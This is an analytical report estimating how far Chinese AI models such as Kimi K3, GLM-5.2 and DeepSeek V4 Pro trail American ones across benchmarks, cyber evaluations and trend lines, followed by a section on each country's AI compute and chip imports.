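Kimi K3 produced an even wider spread of results. When Moonshot AI launched the model on 16 July 2026, it conceded in *Kimi K3* that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It also published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Twenty-four tested vision or agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with software tools. None tested cybersecurity or the handling of very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them.

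Other organisations' tests gave these results:

| Measure | Kimi K3's result | Lag at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Arena's front-end coding ranking | First, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| ECI, using Epoch's September score | 157.3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| FrontierMath | Below GPT-5.2 Pro | More than 7 months |

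On Arena, people compare the work of different models and vote for the better one. Its front-end ranking covers web pages, so K3's first place shows that people preferred the pages it built. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi points out that Arena was the only evidence behind Axios' claim that China had erased the American lead.

FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems far harder than those in school competitions. K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro on it, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. K3 therefore has almost no gap in mathematics on CAISI's suite but one of its longest recorded lags on FrontierMath, and the main difference is how hard the problems are.

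Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 third in the world. On its index, K3 lags by 1.2 to 1.6 months, measured from the releases of Fable 5, which ranks just above it, and Opus 4.8, which ranks just below. scaling01 objects that agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index. scaling01 treats the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general capability.

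The mix of tests explains only part of the difference between the two indexes. scaling01 fitted a formula that converts Artificial Analysis scores into ECI scores, and it predicted 158.3 for K3, one point above Epoch's later figure. Even at 158.3, K3 would have been 2.8 to 4.4 months behind on the ECI, because OpenAI had reached about that level with GPT-5.4 Pro in March and GPT-5.5 in April. Artificial Analysis also judged K3 comparable to GPT-5.5. Counting from GPT-5.5's release gives a lag of 2.8 months on the Artificial Analysis index too, almost twice scaling01's central figure of 1.5 months. When several American models have similar scores, a tiny difference can change which release date an analyst uses.

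One of K3's weakest results comes from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart. It used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. K3 scored 32.2%, against 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none.

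The institutes also tested the models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had completed it in six and seven. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

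UK AISI and CAISI did not give the lag in months, but CAISI's earlier work suggests a rough upper limit. CAISI had found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber capability. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both tests, so it was probably at least as good as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 5.3 months before K3. A lag of about five months or less is compatible with the 44-point gap on ExploitBench because American scores had risen very quickly. In CAISI's ExploitBench run a few weeks earlier, GPT-5.5 had scored only 41% and Mythos Preview 57%. The two runs are only roughly comparable, since GLM-5.2's score rose by 3 points between them.

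The institutes could test only a selection of K3's cyber skills, and they switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which would otherwise have refused some tasks. The results therefore show more than the American models will do for ordinary customers. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so the gap between what a criminal could get from K3 and from the public American models may be much smaller than the tests suggest. Informal tests by outsiders gave conflicting results about K3's ability. thezvi cites one private cyber benchmark on which K3 was similar to GPT-5.5, and a security researcher who found it worse than Grok 4.5 on most of his tests.

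thezvi put the overall lag at a minimum of four months, with a best guess of six. Epoch's score is a better basis for a general figure than any single ranking, so "about five months at launch" is reasonable for K3. That average covers skills on which K3 was level with the frontier and others on which it was more than half a year behind.

### Why the tests disagree

For GLM-5.2, released a month before K3, the developer's figure was also by far the shortest. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which implies a lag of between three weeks and two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) puts the lag at 3.4 months, based on the Artificial Analysis index. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2 overall, which implies a lag of just over six months. On the ECI, GLM-5.2 was 6.9 months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model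 to score higher than it.

One possible cause is contamination, in which a model reproduces test answers that appeared in its training text. A developer can also train towards a visible test without seeing the answers, by generating thousands of similar tasks and rewarding the model for solving them. This makes the model better at such tasks, but its score overstates how much it has improved at everything else. thezvi thinks this second practice is now the more important one, and expects it to inflate K3's scores modestly.

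A held-out benchmark prevents memorisation, but it gives less protection against practice if its tasks have a familiar format. Private tests also don't always expose a weakness. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 scored 1,543 on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of realistic office tasks involving thousands of files, second only to Fable 5's 1,574. K3 was therefore strong at office work, whatever effect its training had on its public scores.

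A saturated test hides differences between high-scoring models. Under the IRT formula, a task's information about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. That product is 0.04 when the chance is 96%, as for V4 Pro on two of the mathematics tests, and 0.25 when it is 46%, as on ARC-AGI-2. So an ARC-AGI-2 task gives roughly six times as much information about V4 Pro's ability as a task on either mathematics test. A simple average ignores this, so several near-perfect scores can make two models look closer than they are.

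Longer tasks also tend to produce longer lags. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on UK AISI's narrow cyber tasks, but on The Last Ones, thezvi quotes the institute as finding, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A long attack requires a model to complete many steps in a row, so a small difference in reliability at each step grows into a large difference at the end. (The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness here comes from distillation, since Anthropic's safeguards would have kept most hacking advice out of the answers it could learn from.)

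Evaluators limit how much a model can read and write on each task, and the limit can change the ranking. CAISI adds up all output tokens, 23% of new input tokens and 2% of all input tokens, including repeated ones. Suppose an agent writes 300,000 tokens, reads 200,000 tokens of new material and processes 10 million input tokens in total because it rereads its notes at every step. Its weighted total is 300,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 546,000 tokens, which is over CAISI's limit of 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified but well within the million it allows for PortBench.

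A strict token limit hurts models that reason at length, and a generous one helps them. Moonshot ran all its benchmarks at maximum effort, and K3 could run only at its maximum reasoning setting when it launched, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A comparison at equal cost might therefore give different results from one without a token limit. K3 cost $0.94 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol ($1.04) and about half as much as Opus 4.8 ($1.80). But on AA-Briefcase it cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task.

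A model's score also depends on elicitation, the work an evaluator does to get the best performance out of it. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. On all three tests, that drop is larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models, so an evaluator using a standard prompt would have mistaken the prompt's effect for a gap in ability.

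Open-weight models are especially easy to test badly because the evaluator or a hosting company has to set them up. To save memory, hosts often store the parameters with fewer digits, which can lower accuracy. CAISI ran a version of GLM-5.2 compressed in this way, apparently the same one that Z.ai gives its own users. It checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's scores on GPQA-Diamond and a mathematics test.

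Those checks are less reassuring for agentic tasks, where scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model run commands and see the results. CAISI gave every model the same simple scaffold, which treats them equally, but a model may do better with software its developer designed for it. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of the prompt, the scaffold and the token limit. If a better set-up would raise a Chinese model's score more than an American one's, the measured lag is too long. Finding out would require testing the models with several set-ups.

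### Few time-horizon results for Chinese models

The research organisation METR measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human would need. The measure suits comparisons between countries because it has no ceiling in principle and emphasises long tasks, but METR has published little about Chinese models.

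METR released preliminary results for several DeepSeek and Qwen models in June 2025. The main finding, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary *METR*, was that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as frontier models from late 2024. That suggests a lag of somewhat more than six months, close to the ECI figure for the same period, though the dates are too vague for a more exact estimate.

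METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may lead it to skip models or measure them late. The blogger louismegatron found that, as of April 2026, METR's older dataset included DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but its newer one included no Chinese models. METR appears to have published no time horizon for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 or K3.

louismegatron used the older data to ask how many attempts a Chinese model would need to match an American rival. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

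r = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would therefore succeed at least once in two attempts 51% of the time. In most of louismegatron's comparisons, two attempts were enough, and the Chinese model was still cheaper. The exception was Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that Opus 4.5 solved half the time.

Assuming independence makes this result too favourable. A model that scores 30% may solve only the same three tasks in ten every time, in which case a second attempt adds nothing. Someone also has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy for a program with automatic tests but hard for a legal memo. Where extra attempts help and successes can be recognised, a cheap model can do the work of a better one, and a lag based on single attempts overstates its practical disadvantage.

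### How to check a claimed lag

- Identify the models on both sides. A lag for one Chinese model is not necessarily China's lag, so look for another Chinese model with a higher score, as Kimi K2.6 had on the ECI when V4 Pro came out.
- Find out who chose the tests, and whether they chose them before seeing the results. If the developer did, treat the lag as a minimum.
- Check which skills the tests cover. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 and credits it to Epoch AI. This looks like Barry's estimate, which covered only cybersecurity.
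- Set aside any test on which both models score above about 95%, and see whether the gap on the remaining tests is wider.
- Compare scores on a public test and a held-out test of the same skill. Then make the same comparison for an American model of similar overall ability, as GPT-5.4 mini was for V4 Pro. A drop is a sign of contamination only if the Chinese model's is larger.
- Look up the token limit, reasoning setting, prompt and scaffold, and whether safeguards were on. An evaluator who has reproduced one of the developer's agentic scores deserves more confidence than one who has reproduced only a multiple-choice score.
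- Convert the margin of error into months. V4 Pro's ECI could be anywhere from 146.9 to 156.9. Measured against the central scores of American models, that is a lag of anything from 1.6 to 12.3 months, although the extremes are unlikely.
- Make sure that all the scores come from the same version of the index. Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026, and its successor K3.1 Pro had 47 in late November, when Tom's Hardware put Fable 5.2 at 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its methods in between, so the lower number does not mean that Moonshot's models had become worse.
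- Look for a second estimate from different tests. V4 Pro's eight months are more credible because CAISI and Epoch reached similar results separately. If two estimates disagree, as they did for K3, report both and name the tests, because their average may not describe any real skill.

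## How the lag has moved since 2023

The longest record of the lag is Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, which covers 2023 to December 2025. The lag averaged seven months over that period, but it peaked at fourteen months in the spring of 2024 and fell to its minimum of four months in 2025.

### The fall in 2024

Chinese developers took fourteen months to catch up with GPT-4. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and Epoch dates the first Chinese model to pass it to May 2024. That model was almost certainly DeepSeek-V2, the only strong Chinese release in Epoch's data for that month, though Epoch does not name it.

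This maximum depends on Epoch AI's rule that scores within one point are equal. In Epoch's September 2026 data, DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4 and no longer ties with it. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, released a month after DeepSeek-V2, does tie, which makes the maximum nearly fifteen months. No Chinese model scored higher than GPT-4 until Qwen2.5-72B in September 2024, eighteen months after GPT-4.

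Two pairs of models fit the four-month minimum. DeepSeek-R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking came out in July 2025, 4.0 months after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The next table recalculates the lag from Epoch's September 2026 scores, counting from the day an American model with a higher central score came out. After the first row, it lists only the Chinese releases that shortened the lag. The range shows what the lag at release would be if the Chinese model's true score were at either end of Epoch's 90% interval. It doesn't account for errors in the American scores.

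| Chinese model | Released | ECI | First better American model | Lag at release (months) | Range (months) | Lag when the next row's model arrived (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-34B | Nov 2023 | 117.0 | GPT-4 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Sep 2024 | 129.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 0.2–18.2 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.4 | 3.4–7.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 7.2 |
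| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 144.8 | o3 | 3.3 | 0–7.2 | 9.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 5.7–9.4 | 8.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 150.9 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.6 | 4.6–8.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 5.2 | 3.4–6.0 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 2.8–7.1 | – |

The lag dropped by fifteen months in one day in September 2024 because the American frontier had risen by only 2.6 points between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. When Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4, it also passed Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and, by a fraction of a point, GPT-4o. The exact date of the drop is uncertain, as the wide range for Qwen2.5-72B shows, but DeepSeek-V3 was at most seven and a half months behind in December, so the drop had happened by the end of the year.

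Under this strict rule, the daily lag averaged about eleven months in 2024, five in 2025 and six in 2026 up to 13 August, the date of the newest model in the data. Epoch probably counted from the last American model that China had matched, which gives longer averages of 6.9 months for 2025 and 7.6 for 2026. By either count, China's lag looks slightly longer in 2026 than in 2025.

The lag shrank during 2026. It averaged 7.4 months until GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April, and 5.6 months from then to mid-August. The score gap narrowed later and faster. It fell from 10.7 points in late April, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, to 5.2 points when Moonshot announced Kimi K3.

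### What a percentage lead means

According to Stanford's AI Index 2025, the best American model led the best Chinese one on Arena by 9.26% in January 2024 and by 1.70% in February 2025. The 2026 edition put the lead at 2.7%.

Arena turns its users' votes into ratings similar to chess ratings. Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the leader's rating minus the follower's. Expressed as a percentage of a rating, this gap depends on an arbitrary starting point. If the leader has 1,499 points and the follower 1,460, the lead is 2.7%. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction, but the lead would fall to 1.6%.

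Win rates avoid this problem. Leading models had ratings of roughly 1,100 to 1,500 in these years. Across that range, a 9.26% lead means voters should prefer the American model 64–69% of the time, a 1.70% lead means 53–54%, and a 2.7% lead means 54–56%. The American advantage was clear to voters in early 2024, but the two later leads are close to an even split, and the rise from 1.70% to 2.7% adds only about two percentage points to the expected win rate.

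The dates also make the narrowing look steadier than it was. In January 2024 no Chinese model had yet matched GPT-4, and in February 2025 DeepSeek-R1 had just been released. On the strict ECI count, the lag fell from more than ten months to about two between those dates, but it had risen to seven months by July 2025.

The AI Index 2025 also compared benchmark scores at the end of 2023 and the end of 2024. The American lead shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 24.3 to 1.6 on the mathematics test MATH, and from 31.6 to 3.7 on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. The lead shrank less, from 13.5 to 8.1, on MMMU, which includes images and still left models plenty of room to improve.

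On the ECI, which has no ceiling, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.2 points at the end of 2023 and 9.6 points at the end of 2024. Much of the convergence on the older tests therefore probably came from American models running out of questions to get right. The lag still fell from 9.6 months to 3.6, because the best American scores had begun to rise much faster and each point represented less time.

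Other percentages have the same weakness. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an estimate by Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, that the performance gap was 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous twelve months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3% and called it the lowest on record, although Stanford had published a lower figure a year and a half earlier. A record low in one series can't be compared with figures from another, and converting any of them into months requires knowing how fast the underlying scores were rising.

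### Open-weight models and Chinese models

Two other series compare open-weight models with closed ones. That is now close to comparing China with the United States, but it wasn't in 2024. When Meta released Llama 3.1-405B in July 2024, the best open-weight model was about one month behind the frontier on the strict ECI count, while the best Chinese model was sixteen months behind.

Chinese models and open models also diverged in 2026, though by less. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, notes that Alibaba has historically sold its largest models only as a service. One of them, Qwen3.7-Max, was the best Chinese model on the ECI from May to July. Counting only open models would have excluded it and made China's measured lag about three weeks longer.

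Epoch AI's October 2025 comparison of open and closed models put the average lag at about three months. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 is four months. The difference is weak evidence that open models fell further behind, because Epoch changed its method. The first figure also includes capability levels at which the open models that caught up were American, and the second covers a period of only a few months.

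The clearest claim that the lag has narrowed comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months, and the leading ones of mid-2026 trailed by four to seven. All the 2026 results are for Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

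AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow cyber tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 suited an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2's four-month lag held at all four levels of difficulty. On AISI's simulated attacks on company networks, the lag was almost seven months.

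AISI regards the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. A model with the hacking skills can also stall in one because it cannot carry out a long plan. Still, of all the parts of the evaluation, the simulated attacks least support the view that the lag has narrowed. On the main one, V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier even then. V4 Pro's lag on that test must therefore be more than seven months, which is outside the published range.

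The 2025 figures come from internal tests that AISI has not published in detail. The two ranges also overlap at six to seven months, and only two models represent 2026. AISI thinks its set-up slightly understates what open models can do, which would make the true lag shorter. This may not affect the direction of the change in the lag if the set-up was similar in both years.

A more serious problem is that the 2026 figures measure the lag behind American models released before April. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warns that its results do not predict how quickly open models will match them. The lag could grow again in the meantime. Barry's later estimate that GLM-5.3 trails by six to seven months on cybersecurity is consistent with a growing lag, although it comes from a different index.

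### Trend lines that disagree

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro includes a chart with one straight line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese ones. The lines diverge, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cites the chart as evidence of a widening gap. CAISI writes only that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which describes a steady lag.

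Both descriptions cannot hold for long. If the American line rises by b points a year and the Chinese line by c, the lag between the lines changes by this many months each year:

12 × (b − c) / b

The lag stays constant if the Chinese and American lines are parallel. If the Chinese line rises three quarters as fast as the American one, the lag grows by three months a year. CAISI has published neither slope, so readers cannot tell from its text how fast the lines are separating.

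Estimates of how fast the lag is growing, based on Epoch's scores, depend on the starting date. The American frontier has gained about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. A trend line through the Chinese models that set a new national best rises by 10.7 points a year if it starts with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. At those rates, the lag would grow by nearly three months a year. If the line starts four months earlier, with Qwen2.5-72B, it rises by 13.0 points a year, and the lag would grow by less than one month a year. The American rate is about the same from either date.

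The first line looks so flat because it starts with R1, which was so close to the frontier when it came out that later progress looks slow by comparison. The slope also depends on where the line ends. Without Kimi K3, the slope since R1 would be 9.6 points a year.

The trend lines that scaling01 fitted to the same index in July 2026 never cross, so on those trends Chinese models would never catch up. Among individual laboratories, Z.ai had been gaining 16.2 points a year, faster than OpenAI at 14.3 but slower than Anthropic at 18.1, or 25 if Mythos Preview is included. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8, but that figure is too low because scaling01's early score for K3 was low. A Chinese laboratory can improve faster than China as a whole because some of its gains may come from catching up with the best Chinese models.

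On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found the opposite trend. The trend lag was only 2.9 months, and Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. Extending the curves would put China ahead in late 2027, with Moonshot passing Anthropic as early as February. This may be because the index stops at 100, which leaves the leader less room to gain. Scaling01 tested this by stretching the scale near its ends, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had the higher peak rates of improvement. Another possible reason is that developers train heavily for the kinds of task that count most in the index.

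In May, two months before scaling01's analysis, The Decoder described the gap on the Artificial Analysis index as fairly constant and used it to question CAISI's chart. By July, the same index seemed to show Chinese models on course to overtake American ones. The main change in between was a few strong Chinese releases, so a projected overtaking date is very unreliable.

### From Kimi K3 to November 2026

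Before Kimi K3, American officials and executives had relied on estimates of a six-to-twelve-month lag, according to Axios. Interconnects thought K3 had cut the lag from a "debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five, and called it the closest an open model had come to the frontier since DeepSeek-R1. But on the ECI, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking was probably closer than K3 in July 2025, when it was 2.7 points behind the best American model, compared with 5.2 for K3.

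Within a month of K3's release, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, with an ECI of 156.4, and DeepSeek released updates of V4 Flash and V4 Pro, with 154.4 and 155.2. All three scored higher than any Chinese model before K3, so the best Chinese models improved that summer even if Epoch has overrated K3 by a point or two.

The American frontier then advanced too, when OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives it an ECI of 167, almost 10 points ahead of K3, so the score gap is again about as large as it was in late April. Astra doesn't change K3's backward-looking lag, but it raises the level that Chinese laboratories have to reach next.

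Several Chinese models followed, too late for Epoch's data from 1 September, but their scores on the Artificial Analysis index give a rough idea of how they compare. Xiaomi cited a comparison that gave its own MiMo-V2.6-Pro 46.3 points, GLM-5.3 45 and K3 44, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026). VentureBeat reported a score of 39 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a smaller model. These scores suggest that MiMo-V2.6-Pro is slightly better than K3. China's lag in late September was about five months if MiMo-V2.6-Pro also beats GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI, and between six and seven months if it doesn't.

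The July and autumn scores are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis moved to version 4.3 of its index on 7 September. K3 scored 57 points in July and 44 in September. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, scored 58 on the new version. The correct comparison is with MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored almost 12 points lower. Comparing Opus 5.5 with K3's July score would wrongly suggest that China had almost caught up.

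The late-November scores that Tom's Hardware reported for Claude Fable 5.2 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are 18 points apart, a wider gap than in September. Part of the increase comes from a change in what the index measures, because Chinese models did worse on some of the tests that Artificial Analysis had recently added, including one that tracks how often a model makes things up. Tom's Hardware also says that the lag could grow to nine months, but that is a forecast based on tighter limits on rented chips and distillation, so it should not appear in a chart of measured lags.

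The other autumn estimates are shorter and fairly close together. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* takes its figure from a report by the software organisation Mozilla. The outlet later gave Mozilla's estimate as three to six months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind, and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a lag of six and a half months across dozens of tests. These figures may not be independent, since writers often draw on the same few indexes.

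### Narrowing, steady or widening?

| Date | Measurer | Measure | Lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to Dec 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, US–China | 7 months on average (4–14) | Large fall in 2024 |
| Oct 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, open–closed | 3 months on average | – |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, open–closed | 4 months on average | Unclear, method changed |
| Jan–Sep 2025 | AISI | Cyber, open–closed | 6–10 months | – |
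| Mid-2026 | AISI | Cyber, open–closed | 4–7 months | Narrowing |
| May 2026 | CAISI | Five domains, US–China | 8 months | Widening on the chart, steady in the text |
| May 2026 | The Decoder | Artificial Analysis index | Not given | Steady |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | ECI trend lines | 6.1 months | Not closing |
| July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis trend lines | 2.9 months | Narrowing |
| July 2026 | Interconnects | Judgement after Kimi K3 | 3–5 months | Narrowing |
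| Sep 2026 | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open–closed | 4 months | – |
| Late 2026 | ChinaTalk | General capability | 6–7 months | – |
| Late 2026 | 80,000 Hours | Dozens of tests | 6.5 months | – |

The narrowing in 2024 is the only change in the lag that is larger than the uncertainty in the estimates. Just before DeepSeek-V2 came out in May 2024, GPT-4 was almost fourteen months old, and no Chinese model in Epoch's data had come close to matching it. The top of the interval for Yi-34B, the best of them, was still well below GPT-4. By the end of the year, the lag was less than eight months even at the bottom of DeepSeek-V3's interval.

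Changes since then are less clear. The strict ECI count rose by about a month and a half between 2025 and 2026, but the lag of a single model is uncertain by more than that. Kimi K2.5 could have been six to nine months behind at launch, and Kimi K3 three to seven. The lag probably did shrink between the two, since the Chinese models released after K3 also scored well, but that covers only half a year. The evidence that the lag has widened depends either on where a trend line starts or on an index that changed its tests.

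The lag in 2025 and 2026 is best summarized as about six months, rising and falling by two or three months as models came out, with no proven trend. GPT-6 Astra and the November scores make a longer lag more likely in 2027. Confirming a longer lag would require scores for GLM-5.3, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same version of an index as the American models they trail.

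## Counting the compute on each side

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5% to 15%, mostly because analysts count different things. Counting the chips that a country's companies own gives a different total from counting the chips located in that country. Neither total shows how much capacity one laboratory can use, which also differs from the compute used in one training run.

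These quantities can differ widely even within one company. Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents (H100e) at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, used only about 1.6 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Google rents many of the others to customers and uses some for services such as recommendations. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the hardware they use. A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia chips that it rents in Malaysia.

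### Chips owned by each country's companies

Epoch AI first estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have supplied, based on financial reports and company disclosures. It then divides the chips among their owners using analysts' estimates, capital spending and its own research on large data centres. It counts chips in H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, so the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as 0.15 of an H100.

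By this method, companies had bought about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, or a little more than 1 million H100e, which was less than any one of the five American companies owned. China's share had been falling. The world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, so China's share would have fallen that year even if its own stock had doubled.

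The 5% covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. It leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from smaller Chinese makers such as Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 200,000 H100 equivalents supplied by the smaller makers. Including them would add one percentage point.

H100-equivalents also measure only arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read its memory, often matters more for serving users, and ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for this. The unit therefore understates how well China's H20s can serve users. It probably overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because their less mature software uses the hardware less efficiently.

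### Why other sources give China 10–15%

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, uses the same ownership data but measures the chips' electrical power. China's share by that measure is about 11.5%, because its hardware needs more electricity for the same arithmetic.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of 81,000 H100e and 170 megawatts of power, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). A November 2026 report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, finds that Horinger has only 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2's power at about 946 megawatts. Horinger therefore has 18% of Colossus 2's power, or about two and a half times as much power per H100e.

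Epoch AI infers Horinger's capacity largely from satellite images. It counts a building as operational once it is complete and shows signs of activity, such as spinning fans on the cooling towers or cars parked outside. It estimates power from the cooling equipment, and computing capacity from the chips likely installed and a reported rack occupancy of about 76%. One building, with 19,000 H100e, was running in June 2025, and three were running by August 2026. Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e for early 2028, which would be about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

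Counting by location also raises China's share. According to Epoch AI's chip-import database, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production, about 10% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States. Smuggled chips probably explain much of the difference between that 10% and China's 5% share by ownership. Epoch's central estimate is that they equal about 3% of the world's compute. Adding them and the smaller Chinese makers' chips to the ownership figure gives a little over 9%. The match is only approximate, because the two datasets use different methods and cover different periods.

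ChinaTalk's 14% also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so it measures access to compute. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) quotes the 15% from Epoch, which probably calculated it from an older list of large computing clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data on such clusters up to July 2025 and treated the Chinese figures as a lower bound, because coverage was limited and China publishes little. If the list also missed American clusters, a share calculated from it could be too high or too low.

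Chinese figures offer a rough check on Epoch's count. Tao reported from an industry conference that China had 788 exaFLOPS of AI computing capacity in June 2025. The market researcher IDC expected 1,037 by December. (One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, here in 16-bit arithmetic.) An H100 performs about a thousandth of an exaFLOPS, so IDC's figure equals roughly 1 million H100e, close to Epoch's. However, a reader of ChinaTalk pointed to a government speech that gave 1,590 exaFLOPS for the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100e if it also refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

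### Export controls and legal imports, 2022 to November 2026

American rules have largely determined which chips Chinese companies could buy. The estimates in this table come from ChinaTalk, which drew on Epoch's data.

| Period | Main Nvidia chips sold legally to China | Chips bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
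| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1.5 million | 224,000 |

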